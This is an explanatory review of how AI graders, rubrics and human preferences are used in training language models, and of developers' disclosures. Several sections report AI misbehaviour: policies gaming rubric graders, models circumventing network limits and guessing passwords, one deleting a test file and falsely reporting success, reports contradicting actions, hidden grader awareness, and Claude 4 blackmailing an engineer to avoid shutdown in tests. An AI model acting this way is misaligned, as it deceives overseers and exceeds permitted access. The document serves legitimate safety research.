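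Gunjal and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians', even though the test used physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the physicians. Rubrics written without reference answers did worse. RubricBench's graders had no reference answers, which probably explains some of their difficulty. A model seems to write good criteria more reliably when it has an expert's answer than when it must work out for itself what an expert would want.

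The evidence for correcting a model's drafts is less direct, because none of these studies trained a policy on corrected rubrics. Some show that expert examples help. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models write rubrics more like human-written ones after seeing human-written rubrics for similar questions. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's first rubrics for scientific writing scored model-written text above expert prose, partly because they rewarded sections written to cover the whole paper. After four rounds of revision against expert examples, the rubrics scored expert prose higher.

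Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which they say is still much faster than writing them from scratch. As with other drafts, an expert who reads a plausible list may not notice what is missing.

### Rubrics and preferences from the same lawyers

All of this assumes that scoring against a rubric identifies the better response. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing rubric scoring with ordinary preference judgements. The study used 30 legal tasks, with expert rubrics, from the legal AI company Harvey. The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate responses, varying qualities such as depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position.

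The 51 lawyers who took part used rubrics on some tasks and compared pairs on others, without knowing which response was meant to be better. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences:

| Measure | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the better response | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after combining judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
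| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The second row shows a much larger difference than the first because combining judgements magnifies small differences. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 preferences per task. If judgements are independent and each is right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

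Preferences ranked whole responses better than rubrics did and took less than half the time. Rubrics often didn't distinguish between responses, with about three quarters of comparisons on individual criteria ending in a tie. GPT-5.4 also did better with preferences. When it used rubrics, it gave better responses more positive points but also more penalties, which cancelled the benefit.

The lawyers may have favored longer responses, which were usually the better ones. To test this, the researchers collected 300 more comparisons in which they had reversed which response was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If all of that were bias, the lawyers' preferences would have been right about 56% of the time without it, hardly better than rubrics. But some of the preference for length may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis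 often needs more words.

Rubrics explained judgements better than preferences, which come without reasons. A low rubric score shows which requirements a response failed, and someone can check each of those verdicts. A model can also use a rubric to score new responses without another lawyer's time, whereas developers using preferences must first train a reward model on them. Yang and colleagues did not train policies on either signal, so their results don't show which would make a better reward. They also used only one set of rubrics, and a set written to capture depth and judgement might have done better.

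### When a response meets the criteria but is still poor

The lawyers' results support a common objection to rubrics, that a list of criteria doesn't capture everything that makes a response good. Training makes the problem worse, because the policy isn't rewarded for qualities the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports four training runs in which the rubric score rose while strong model judges, comparing whole responses without the rubric, preferred the starting model. A more accurate grader roughly halved the decline in quality but didn't stop it. In the best case, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the starting model. It had learned to satisfy the listed criteria, but its responses had become less factually precise, less relevant and longer.

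Adding up the criteria also lets a response make up for a critical omission with easy points. In the ibuprofen rubric, a response that asks about the tablet and suggests an alternative but never gives the warning scores 0.5, the same as one that gives only the warning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that policies learn to exploit this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents it by setting the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. If the warning were marked as essential, the first response would score 0 and the second would still score 0.5.

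That rule protects only the criteria on the list. To account for qualities the list omits, a developer can add a score for the response as a whole. The grader in *MetaRubric* (2026) marks each criterion and also rates the whole response on how well its claims are supported and on its relevance, coherence and concision. Unsupported claims lower the overall rating even if no criterion mentions them.

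Suppose the rubric counts for 70% of the reward and the overall rating for 30%. A padded response that scores 0.9 on the rubric and 0.3 overall gets 0.72. A clearer one that scores 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.83, so it ranks higher despite its lower rubric score. The single rating that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues is a related solution, because the grader saw the criteria but could also consider anything else it noticed.

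An overall score also brings back the weaknesses that rubrics were meant to remove. Without a rubric, the graders in RubricBench were often misled by length and polish, and NVIDIA excluded "helpfulness" from its principles because it was a verdict on the whole response. The policy can go back to exploiting those biases if the overall score counts for too much. Too little weight still rewards padding, and in the example the padded response would again get the higher reward if the overall score counted for less than about 14% of the total. A developer can't find the right balance from the rubric scores themselves, and needs people to compare whole responses from the trained policies.

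## How grading errors pass into the trained model

Grading errors that favor length or polish can do more harm than the same number of random errors. Suppose careful raters compare concise answers with padded ones and choose the concise answer 60% of the time. One grader makes the same choices but flips 20% of its labels at random. Another picks the padded answer regardless of content in 30% of comparisons and chooses as the raters would in the rest.

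| Source of labels | Concise answer wins | Labels that differ from the raters' | Score difference a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 60% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Grader with random errors | 56% | 20% | 0.24 |
| Grader that favours length | 42% | 18% | −0.32 |

Suppose raters prefer a concise answer to a longer one in 60% of comparisons. A grader that agrees with them 80% of the time and makes random errors picks the concise answer in 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). A grader with a length bias always picks the longer answer when raters prefer it, but picks the concise answer only 70% of the time when raters prefer that one. It therefore picks the concise answer in only 42% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), and a reward model trained on its labels learns to prefer padding. The biased grader still agrees with raters 82% of the time, so a developer who chose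 the grader with the higher agreement rate would get the worse policy.

Collecting more labels helps only with random errors. The majority vote of 100 labels with random errors favours the wrong answer about one time in ten, and the majority vote of 1,000 almost never does. With the biased grader, the majority vote of 1,000 labels is wrong almost every time. Random flips can't reverse the order unless they affect more than half of the labels, but they slow learning because the developer needs nearly three times as many labels for the same certainty. The length bias reverses the order once it determines more than a sixth of the comparisons, at which point only 10% of the labels are wrong.

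### How training magnifies a small bias

The example treats the answers as fixed, but training changes what the policy writes. If 2% of a policy's responses cite sources that don't exist, and the grader always fails to detect this, it could still grade 90% of a test sample correctly because these responses are rare.

Now suppose the grader scores responses with invented sources 0.4 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and that β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, is 0.1. The policy that best balances reward and penalty would then have its odds of producing such a response multiplied by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises their share of responses from 2% to 53%. The grader would be right about only 43% of the policy's responses. Random errors don't have this effect, because they don't consistently favour any kind of response.

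A developer can limit the damage by having people judge a sample of the policy's latest responses, then retesting or retraining the grader on those judgements. Meta's experiments with maths graders support this, since the best policy came from a grader trained on that policy's own answers. The approach works only if the people judging the responses can spot the fault, so they would need time to look up the sources.

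### Biases in current graders

Length is a common source of bias and misled many of the graders in RubricBench. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PReMISE*, a study from Amazon, that a criterion such as length can give different scores to the two responses in many pairs, yet match people's preferences only about half the time. They tested each criterion on pairs that people had already compared, and kept it only if the preferred response usually scored higher. Graders that used the remaining criteria picked the preferred response 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%.

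Showing a grader each pair of answers in both orders can cancel position bias, but its preference for its own work is harder to remove. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If a developer used such a model to compare human-written and model-written answers, training on its labels could make the policy's answers less like the better human ones.

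Anthropic often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models, so it tests for a narrower kind of favouritism. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with that model, describes the method. A small Claude model produced transcripts of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. Each grader scored the safety of the behaviour on a ten-point scale. The researchers sometimes told the grader that Claude had produced the transcript and sometimes that another company's model had.

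Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to work it believed was Claude's. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and indistinguishable from zero for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show the bias clearly, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 puts it at only 0.1 points.

These figures measure the effect of telling a grader who the author is. They don't rule out a preference for Claude's style, which could affect a grader that hasn't been told the author. Style is much harder for a developer to hide than a name, so a grader from another company is a useful second check.

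How much a grader's favouritism matters also depends on what the developer compares. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, and all the responses to that prompt come from the same policy, so a bonus of 0.1 for every response would cancel out. The bonus would not cancel out if the grader were choosing between responses from different models, or deciding whether an agent's behaviour was safe enough.

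### Policies checked by a stronger judge

The clearest way to see whether a policy has learned a grader's errors is to have a better judge score the same policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers fine-tuned versions of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as graders, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. They trained policies against each version and had OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b judge the results.

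All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from the graders that trained them. Rewards rose fastest for policies trained with non-reasoning graders, but the larger model's scores for those policies fell very low. Its scores for policies trained with reasoning graders peaked higher and then also fell, though less severely. A developer who saw only the training rewards would have preferred the non-reasoning graders and kept training for too long.

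Reasoning therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it, at least in graders this small. A developer could score a sample of responses with a stronger judge throughout training and keep the version of the policy from before the decline. But the stronger judge in this experiment was also a language model, and if it shared a bias with the smaller graders, its scores could keep rising while the responses got worse.

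People who play no part in producing the reward can provide a further check. Two hundred comparisons would clearly show a decline as large as those in the rubric experiments, where model judges preferred the starting model more than 60% of the time. At Lambert's prices, these comparisons would cost between $200 and a few thousand dollars. The raters need enough time and evidence to judge the answers, since Wen and colleagues showed that training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people.

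### Why agreement between graders isn't enough

Using several graders reduces random errors, but not a bias that most of them share.

Roy and colleagues measured this problem in graders that follow written criteria. In their example, a grader told to reward answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear" might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days. Several graders could make the same mistake because they are all given the same vague instruction.

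To test a criterion, the researchers had one model write responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A grader scored the responses. Another model, which saw neither the score nor the strategy, then judged whether the high-scoring responses violated that purpose. With one set of criteria, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded.

The researchers then revised the criteria using examples of responses that graders had wrongly accepted. They kept a revision only if it reduced the success rate on separate test cases without making the graders agree much less with each other. The success rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between graders barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so a developer tracking only agreement would have seen no improvement.

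They also compared criteria from six different methods. One method's criteria produced the most agreement, but another's were the hardest to exploit, and attempts to exploit even those succeeded 30% of the time. These rates come from a model that was trying to exploit each criterion, so they overstate how often ordinary responses would do so. The rate under reinforcement learning would fall somewhere in between, because the policy is not told to exploit the grader but training reinforces whatever earns a high score.

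### How Claude models review training transcripts

Anthropic looks for signs of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. Its figures cover loopholes in tests and other programs as well as errors by model graders.

Training produces far too many transcripts for people to read. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand from across much of the training process. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in pieces, then summarised the summaries, and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers read these summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

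This review found that Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The tools flagged the model in about 0.2% of episodes for gaining more access to its computer environment than the task allowed. A person who read 500 random transcripts would have only a 5% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of them. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 30 cases.

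Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a review of similar size that used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also made assumptions about the grader and, based on them, submitted answers that its reasoning had shown to be wrong. In a few environments, long stretches of reasoning became almost unreadable, with invented jargon and odd punctuation, which makes this kind of review harder for people and models.

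The researchers use the summaries to decide where to look, so they could miss a problem that a summary leaves out. A Claude reviewer may also overlook the same things as the Claude model in training. Outside checks are therefore valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its own evaluations did not catch, including one in which a model read files outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

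### Cheating that earned a reward

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task materials, and judge whether each attempt had earned a reward. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, every model made such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

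Successful attempts were much rarer. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The success rate matters more for training because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A rate of 0.06% would still mean 600 rewards for cheating per million episodes, plus any for cheating that Opus 4.8 missed.

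A separate check measured how often a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. In a shared set of environments, this happened in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. A grader that relied on those reports would reward work the model had never done.

The 0.06% figure doesn't cover tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen, where Anthropic found a much larger problem. Some of these tasks opened on a login page without giving the model a password, so training rewarded it for guessing one. Researchers noticed this while reading transcripts themselves. They then built new tests with login pages in environments that had not shown this fault during training. Every production Claude model they tested tried to guess the password or find a way in on every task, and Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of attempts.

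Anthropic concludes that the behaviour had spread beyond the faulty tasks. The result is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how much the faulty rewards contributed, because Anthropic didn't compare the model with one trained without them. A model might also guess passwords because it has learned to keep trying to finish a task.

An audit of all the computer-use environments found that around half either rewarded some form of hacking or gave the model an accessible way to do it. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs until it could improve them, and added new ones that discourage hacking. It had tested the original environments before using them, but with older models that could not find some of the loopholes, and it had not rechecked them as its models and tests improved. It has since found that weaker models can find more of these loopholes with much more computing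 time and better instructions. Developers also need to retest graders, because a stronger policy can find errors that an earlier one never reached.

### When a model's reasoning refers to its grader

A policy can exploit a grader more precisely if it can predict what the grader rewards. Anthropic calls it grader awareness when a model's reasoning refers to a grader or reward, whether the grader is a model or a program. Most such cases involve no cheating.

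In its written output during training, Mythos 5.1 often mentioned being graded. Opus 4.8 checked for such remarks and ignored them if the prompt had already mentioned a grader. The remarks appeared in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. Their rate stayed fairly constant afterwards, so the habit had probably formed before reinforcement learning began. Claude Opus 5 made such remarks at a similar rate on matched coding tasks.

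In environments meant to train honesty, helpfulness and safe behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. Anthropic is more concerned about awareness in these environments because it could undermine the company's oversight. If a model behaves safely only when it expects a grader, good training scores are weak evidence of how it will treat users.

To detect awareness of grading that Mythos 5 didn't express in writing, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic took 50 random points from each coding transcript and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions referred to grading. It found that awareness was common in environments whose model graders were easier to exploit, and that the model almost never expressed it in writing. Awareness also increased during training. Because this method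 measures internal activity, its results can't be compared directly with the rates for Mythos 5.1. The tool can also produce false descriptions, but a separate measurement of the model's activity showed a similar pattern.

Most of the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing actions to satisfy it. Two cases from the training of Mythos Preview stood out. In one, the model used a forbidden method and falsely stated in its code that it had not. In the other, it deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. In both cases, the tool's descriptions included concern about a grader that the model never expressed in its written reasoning. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden activity caused the behaviour.

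The researchers tested for a causal effect in a version of Mythos 5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its rewards also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic describes the habits as "not even obviously desirable". The changes were mostly in presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in harmful behaviour.

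Grader awareness was much lower in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model, so behaviour that depends on it may not carry over to real use. Rewriting training prompts to look more like real requests reduced the same habits and lowered the rewards, but it reduced grader awareness only modestly. More realistic prompts may help, but they don't correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

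## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have disclosed

The main official sources on how much developers rely on models to judge outputs are system cards, the research that companies publish about their own models, and the summaries of training data that EU law now requires. Their statements about who judges outputs are mostly a sentence or two long, and many could describe more than one division of work between people and models.

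### Anthropic's system cards

The clearest statement about the role of people is a short passage on crowd workers that Anthropic repeats from card to card. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic writes that it uses data platforms to hire workers who help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Preference selection produces human preference labels. In adversarial testing, workers try to provoke bad behaviour. Safety evaluation and preference selection could each supply training data or only assess finished models. For example, a developer can use workers' preferences to train a reward model or to decide which of two finished models to release. It is also unclear from the passage whether workers see a model's critique or suggestion when they rate outputs.

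The passage has hardly changed since Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it is poor evidence about trends. Anthropic could have hired many more workers or dismissed most of them in that period without having to change the wording.

In the cards for Opus 4.5 and for Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, Anthropic named two of its post-training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It also listed data from labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. Anthropic left both statements out of the card for Opus 4.8. It wrote instead that post-training aimed at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and act. As sources, it listed public and private datasets and "synthetic data generated by other models".

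Anthropic used almost the same words for Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and again for Fable 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) saw no meaningful change in the training section of the Fable 5.2 card.

The new wording shows that Anthropic became less specific about its methods, but it is weak evidence that the methods changed. Human feedback and contractors disappear from the section just as synthetic data appears, which could suggest that models replaced people. But the next passage in the same cards, on crowd workers, still includes preference selection, and "private datasets" could also include labels bought from a vendor.

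The Fable 5.1 card gives slightly more detail about rewards. When explaining grader awareness, Anthropic notes that the grader in a training task may be a language model or a fixed program. Anthropic therefore used both model graders and verifiable rewards in its reinforcement learning, though the card doesn't give the share of either.

Commercial secrecy probably explains some of the gaps. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions and look for anything misleading or missing. The instructions ruled out disclosing "competitively sensitive information". Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, and its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out. The review did not cover the section on training data, but the same restriction would plausibly apply to the number of labels a company buys.

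### What Anthropic says about training Claude 4 and later models

The research post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail than any of the cards. It explains how Anthropic responded to a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the "vast majority" of the data meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. None of that chat data showed the model using tools to act on its own, as it did in the tests.

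This phrase is the closest Anthropic has come in these documents to giving a proportion. It contrasts chat with tasks that involve tools, not human labels with AI labels. It covers only the data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so it leaves out training in maths and coding, where programs can often supply the reward. It describes a model family from 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

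Even so, the statement suggests that human preferences were still central to that part of Claude's training. An experiment by Wen and colleagues, which compared their unsupervised labels with Anthropic's production human labels, also suggests this.

The post also describes Anthropic's next attempt, in which models did most of the judging. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of scenarios in which an AI system could reach its goal by unethical means. A model judge then removed the responses in which the system acted unethically, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests, for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

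| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| AI faces a dilemma, a model judge filters the responses | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses written under instructions to weigh ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| User faces a dilemma, Claude gives advice and then rewrites it | 3 million | 1% |
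| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

Filtering alone helped little, even though every remaining example showed the right behaviour in a scenario much like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering by scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which worked even less well than filtering with the judge. They believe the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. If it had been trained mainly on chats, it would have had to extrapolate to them.

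The most efficient data came from a longer procedure. The researchers split the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem. Claude drafted the user's message, improved it, and wrote a response with extra instructions to follow the constitution. It then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible. Omitting this final rewrite raised the rate of harmful behaviour from 1% to 19%, while omitting the step that improved the user's message made no clear difference.

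The most important step was therefore a model's judgement of how well a response met a standard. People wrote the standard and designed the procedure. The procedure resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, in which a model revised its own answers. It produces examples to imitate instead of preference labels or scores, so a count of labels would not include it.

Anthropic also found ways to improve Claude's behaviour without anyone judging responses. It had models write documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, then trained models on this text. Training on a large set of it reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of tools to existing chat tasks and made the background instructions more varied. Although the tools weren't useful for the tasks, training on the altered tasks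 reduced harmful behaviour faster than training on the originals.

Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used the same prompts in reinforcement learning "with appropriately aligned rewards", but they don't say whether people, a reward model or a prompted grader supplied those rewards. They also list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 card still listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the new data must at first have supplemented human feedback rather than replaced it. The post doesn't give the mix of the two for any later model.

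### Training summaries under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard form. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July 2026, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" under both text and images. This confirms that Opus 5 learned from preference data, but the data could have come from contractors, users, models or all three.

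The rest of the form doesn't settle the matter, because its questions are about where content came from. It has sections on public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. For synthetic data, the company has to name the types of model that produced it. Anthropic lists language models, vision-language models and speech-to-text models, some of which are not on the market. The form has no field for who judged an output or how the company used each kind of data.

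Preference labels are hard to classify on a form that separates synthetic data from private third-party data. Suppose Claude writes two answers about ibuprofen and a contractor picks one. The answers are synthetic, but the contractor's choice might count as private third-party data. If a model picks instead, the whole record is synthetic. Anthropic could truthfully tick the same boxes in both cases. Under private data, it writes only that it obtained datasets covering "diverse domains and content types".

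The form's purpose most likely explains the gap. It has fields for licensing agreements, names of web crawlers, domains visited, respect for copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content. These help people find out whether a company might have used their work. The fields were not designed to show how a company decides which outputs are good, and a company can complete all of them without explaining this.

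The size figures don't show whether models labeled the data either. The form has three bands for text, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. If a developer has 5 million preference labels and each comparison contains 1,500 tokens, the comparisons total 7.5 billion tokens, or at most 0.075% of the text for a model in the highest band. The developer could replace every human label with a model's without changing the summary.

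The section on user data describes another possible source of human judgement. Anthropic may train on chats when users send feedback, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or when they otherwise allow it. A thumbs-down is a human judgement of an output, usually made without a model's help, but the summary doesn't specify whether the clicks themselves become training signals. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models.

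OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is less specific about post-training. OpenAI also chooses the highest band, and describes the text as a mixture of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text, without mentioning preference data. "Human-generated text" could cover answers written by contractors, but the examples that follow are web pages, reference works, technical documents and source code.

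### OpenAI's cards and research

In its system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses the same standard wording to list information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its data sources. This confirms that paid trainers contribute to the data, but not whether they write example answers, choose between responses, draft rubrics or do something else. Like Anthropic's passage on crowd workers, the sentence could remain accurate even if the company's practice changed a great deal.

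People also supply difficult prompts for testing, which is a different job from judging the responses. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports results on difficult requests taken from real use and from people who deliberately tried to make its models misbehave.

OpenAI has disclosed in its research that models scored responses during reinforcement learning for GPT-5, as Yuan and colleagues described, and for the earlier o-series reasoning models.

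The company still used human labels in training, though. In 2026, Sodhi and colleagues described reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements, the largest figure for human labels in any of these statements. "Millions" is imprecise, and there is no comparable figure for AI labels. The two sets of statements are compatible, since the reward models that score responses can themselves be trained on human labels.

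### Google's published research

Google researchers have run some of the most careful experiments on both kinds of label, including those by Lee and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. But neither study describes how Google labels data or scores outputs when it trains Gemini. A company may publish methods it never uses in a product and keep others that it does use private, so these experiments can't be grouped with Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about what they do in production.

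### The statements compared

The table sorts the main production statements by the arrangement they describe.

| Source | Date | Statement | Arrangement | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | February 2026 | Post-training used human feedback and AI feedback | Both human and AI labels or scores | None |
| Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude 4's data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was mostly chat data for learning from human feedback | Human preference labels, aided or unaided | "Vast majority" |
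| Kutasov and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude rewrote responses to fit the constitution | Examples written and revised by a model | 3 million tokens in one experiment |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 training summary | July 2026 | Reinforcement learning used preference data | Source of the labels not given | None for preference data |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | September 2026 | Workers carry out preference selection | Human rating, aided or unaided | None |
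| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card | September 2026 | A grader in training may be a language model or a program | Model grader or verifiable reward | None |
| Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI | 2025 | Two reward models score GPT-5's responses | Scores from models | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card | 2026 | Users, trainers and researchers provide or generate data | Human contribution, role not given | None |
| Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI | 2026 | Reward models learned from human preference judgements | Human preference labels, aided or unaided | Millions |
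| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra training summary | 2026 | Training text included synthetic and human-generated text | Not given | None for labels |

None of these statements gives the ratio of human to AI labels, the number of human raters, how often raters see a model's suggestion, or how often anyone checks a model grader's scores against a person's judgement.

A single percentage for the human share would mean little unless the developer explained what it had counted. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 2 million preference labels, half from people and half from a model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores 50 million responses and a prompted grader scores another 50 million. People supplied 50% of the labels but 0% of the 100 million scores. If half of the reward model's scores count as human because half of its labels were, the figure is 25%. A company could defend any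 of these three numbers. Annotators' undisclosed use of chatbots would also make the human count uncertain.

A more useful disclosure would give separate counts for each stage of training and each type of task, and would state whether a model helped the raters. Anthropic published figures like these in its 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which counted human and AI comparisons separately, so readers can calculate the proportion of each and see which judgements the company left to a model.

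## What developers of open-weight models report

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The accompanying technical reports usually describe post-training in more detail than Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. They often explain which tasks a program checks, which a model grades and where people are involved, but they seldom give the number of human labels.

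### A separate judge for each kind of task

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that in the main stage of reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the training system sends each response to the program or reward model assigned to its task. For competitive programming, the system compiles the policy's code, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less. NVIDIA trained on 2,847 programming problems from past olympiad-level contests.

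NVIDIA then trained several copies of the model as specialists, which it calls teachers. It trained the reasoning teacher mostly on science questions, with some maths and programming. Tests again checked the code, but the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the science and maths answers. Training used 4,096 responses in each of 80 updates, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to check about 311,000 of them.

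A program did all the grading for the video teacher. It marked multiple-choice answers as right or wrong and scored how accurately the model followed an object from frame to frame. A response with badly formatted reasoning received an advantage of −5 even if its answer was correct, far below the −1.41 in the earlier GRPO example. Long reasoning could reduce a correct answer's reward by up to 5%.

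A program can't check an ordinary conversation in this way, so the alignment teacher learned from a generative reward model. The reward model compares each response with one written by Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and scores it on separate criteria. The reward is the average of those scores. For an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used a single overall score and compared the policy's responses with each other in a cycle.

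When responses are compared in a cycle, a mediocre response can outscore a good one because its neighbours happen to be worse. Comparing every response with the same text avoids this problem. But if the policy learns to beat Gemma's response easily every time, the scores may bunch together at the top, and equal scores provide no training signal for GRPO. NVIDIA changed the comparison and the scoring at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the finished model how much either change helped.

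### How people's preferences reach the final model

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, on votes from the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and on synthetic safety data. The reward model's accuracy on two public tests and one internal test rose steadily during training. Those tests measure how well it judges stored responses, and Lee and colleagues found that higher accuracy at this doesn't guarantee a better policy.

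For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA added "newly collected preference data" to the alignment training. The phrase could cover labels from people, models or both.

NVIDIA still had to combine the specialists into one model. It used on-policy distillation, in which the final model, called the student, writes a response and the relevant teacher calculates how probable it would have made each token. The training signal for a token is

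A = ln(p_teacher / p_student)

If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, A is 0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, A is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. A second round of distillation makes these corrections smaller by replacing the teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the second example, this changes A from −1.39 to −0.16.

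No grader scores the response at this point, but some human judgement still reaches the student indirectly. People's choices between two answers help train the grader, the grader's scores help train the alignment teacher, and the teacher's probabilities help train the student. A count of the labels or scores used in the last stage would miss this human judgement. The alignment teacher supplied the signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

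NVIDIA has changed the order of the stages from one Nemotron model to the next. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in turn. But *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate stage for software engineering, because attempts at those tasks took so long that they held up everything else. It also describes a final stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA went back to mixing verifiable rewards and reward-model scores in one stage before training the specialists.

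### Policies that grade themselves

DeepSeek has gone further than NVIDIA in merging the grader with the policy. In 2025, it trained R1's reasoning with programs that checked answers, and it had not yet used its generative grader, DeepSeek-GRM, in reinforcement learning.

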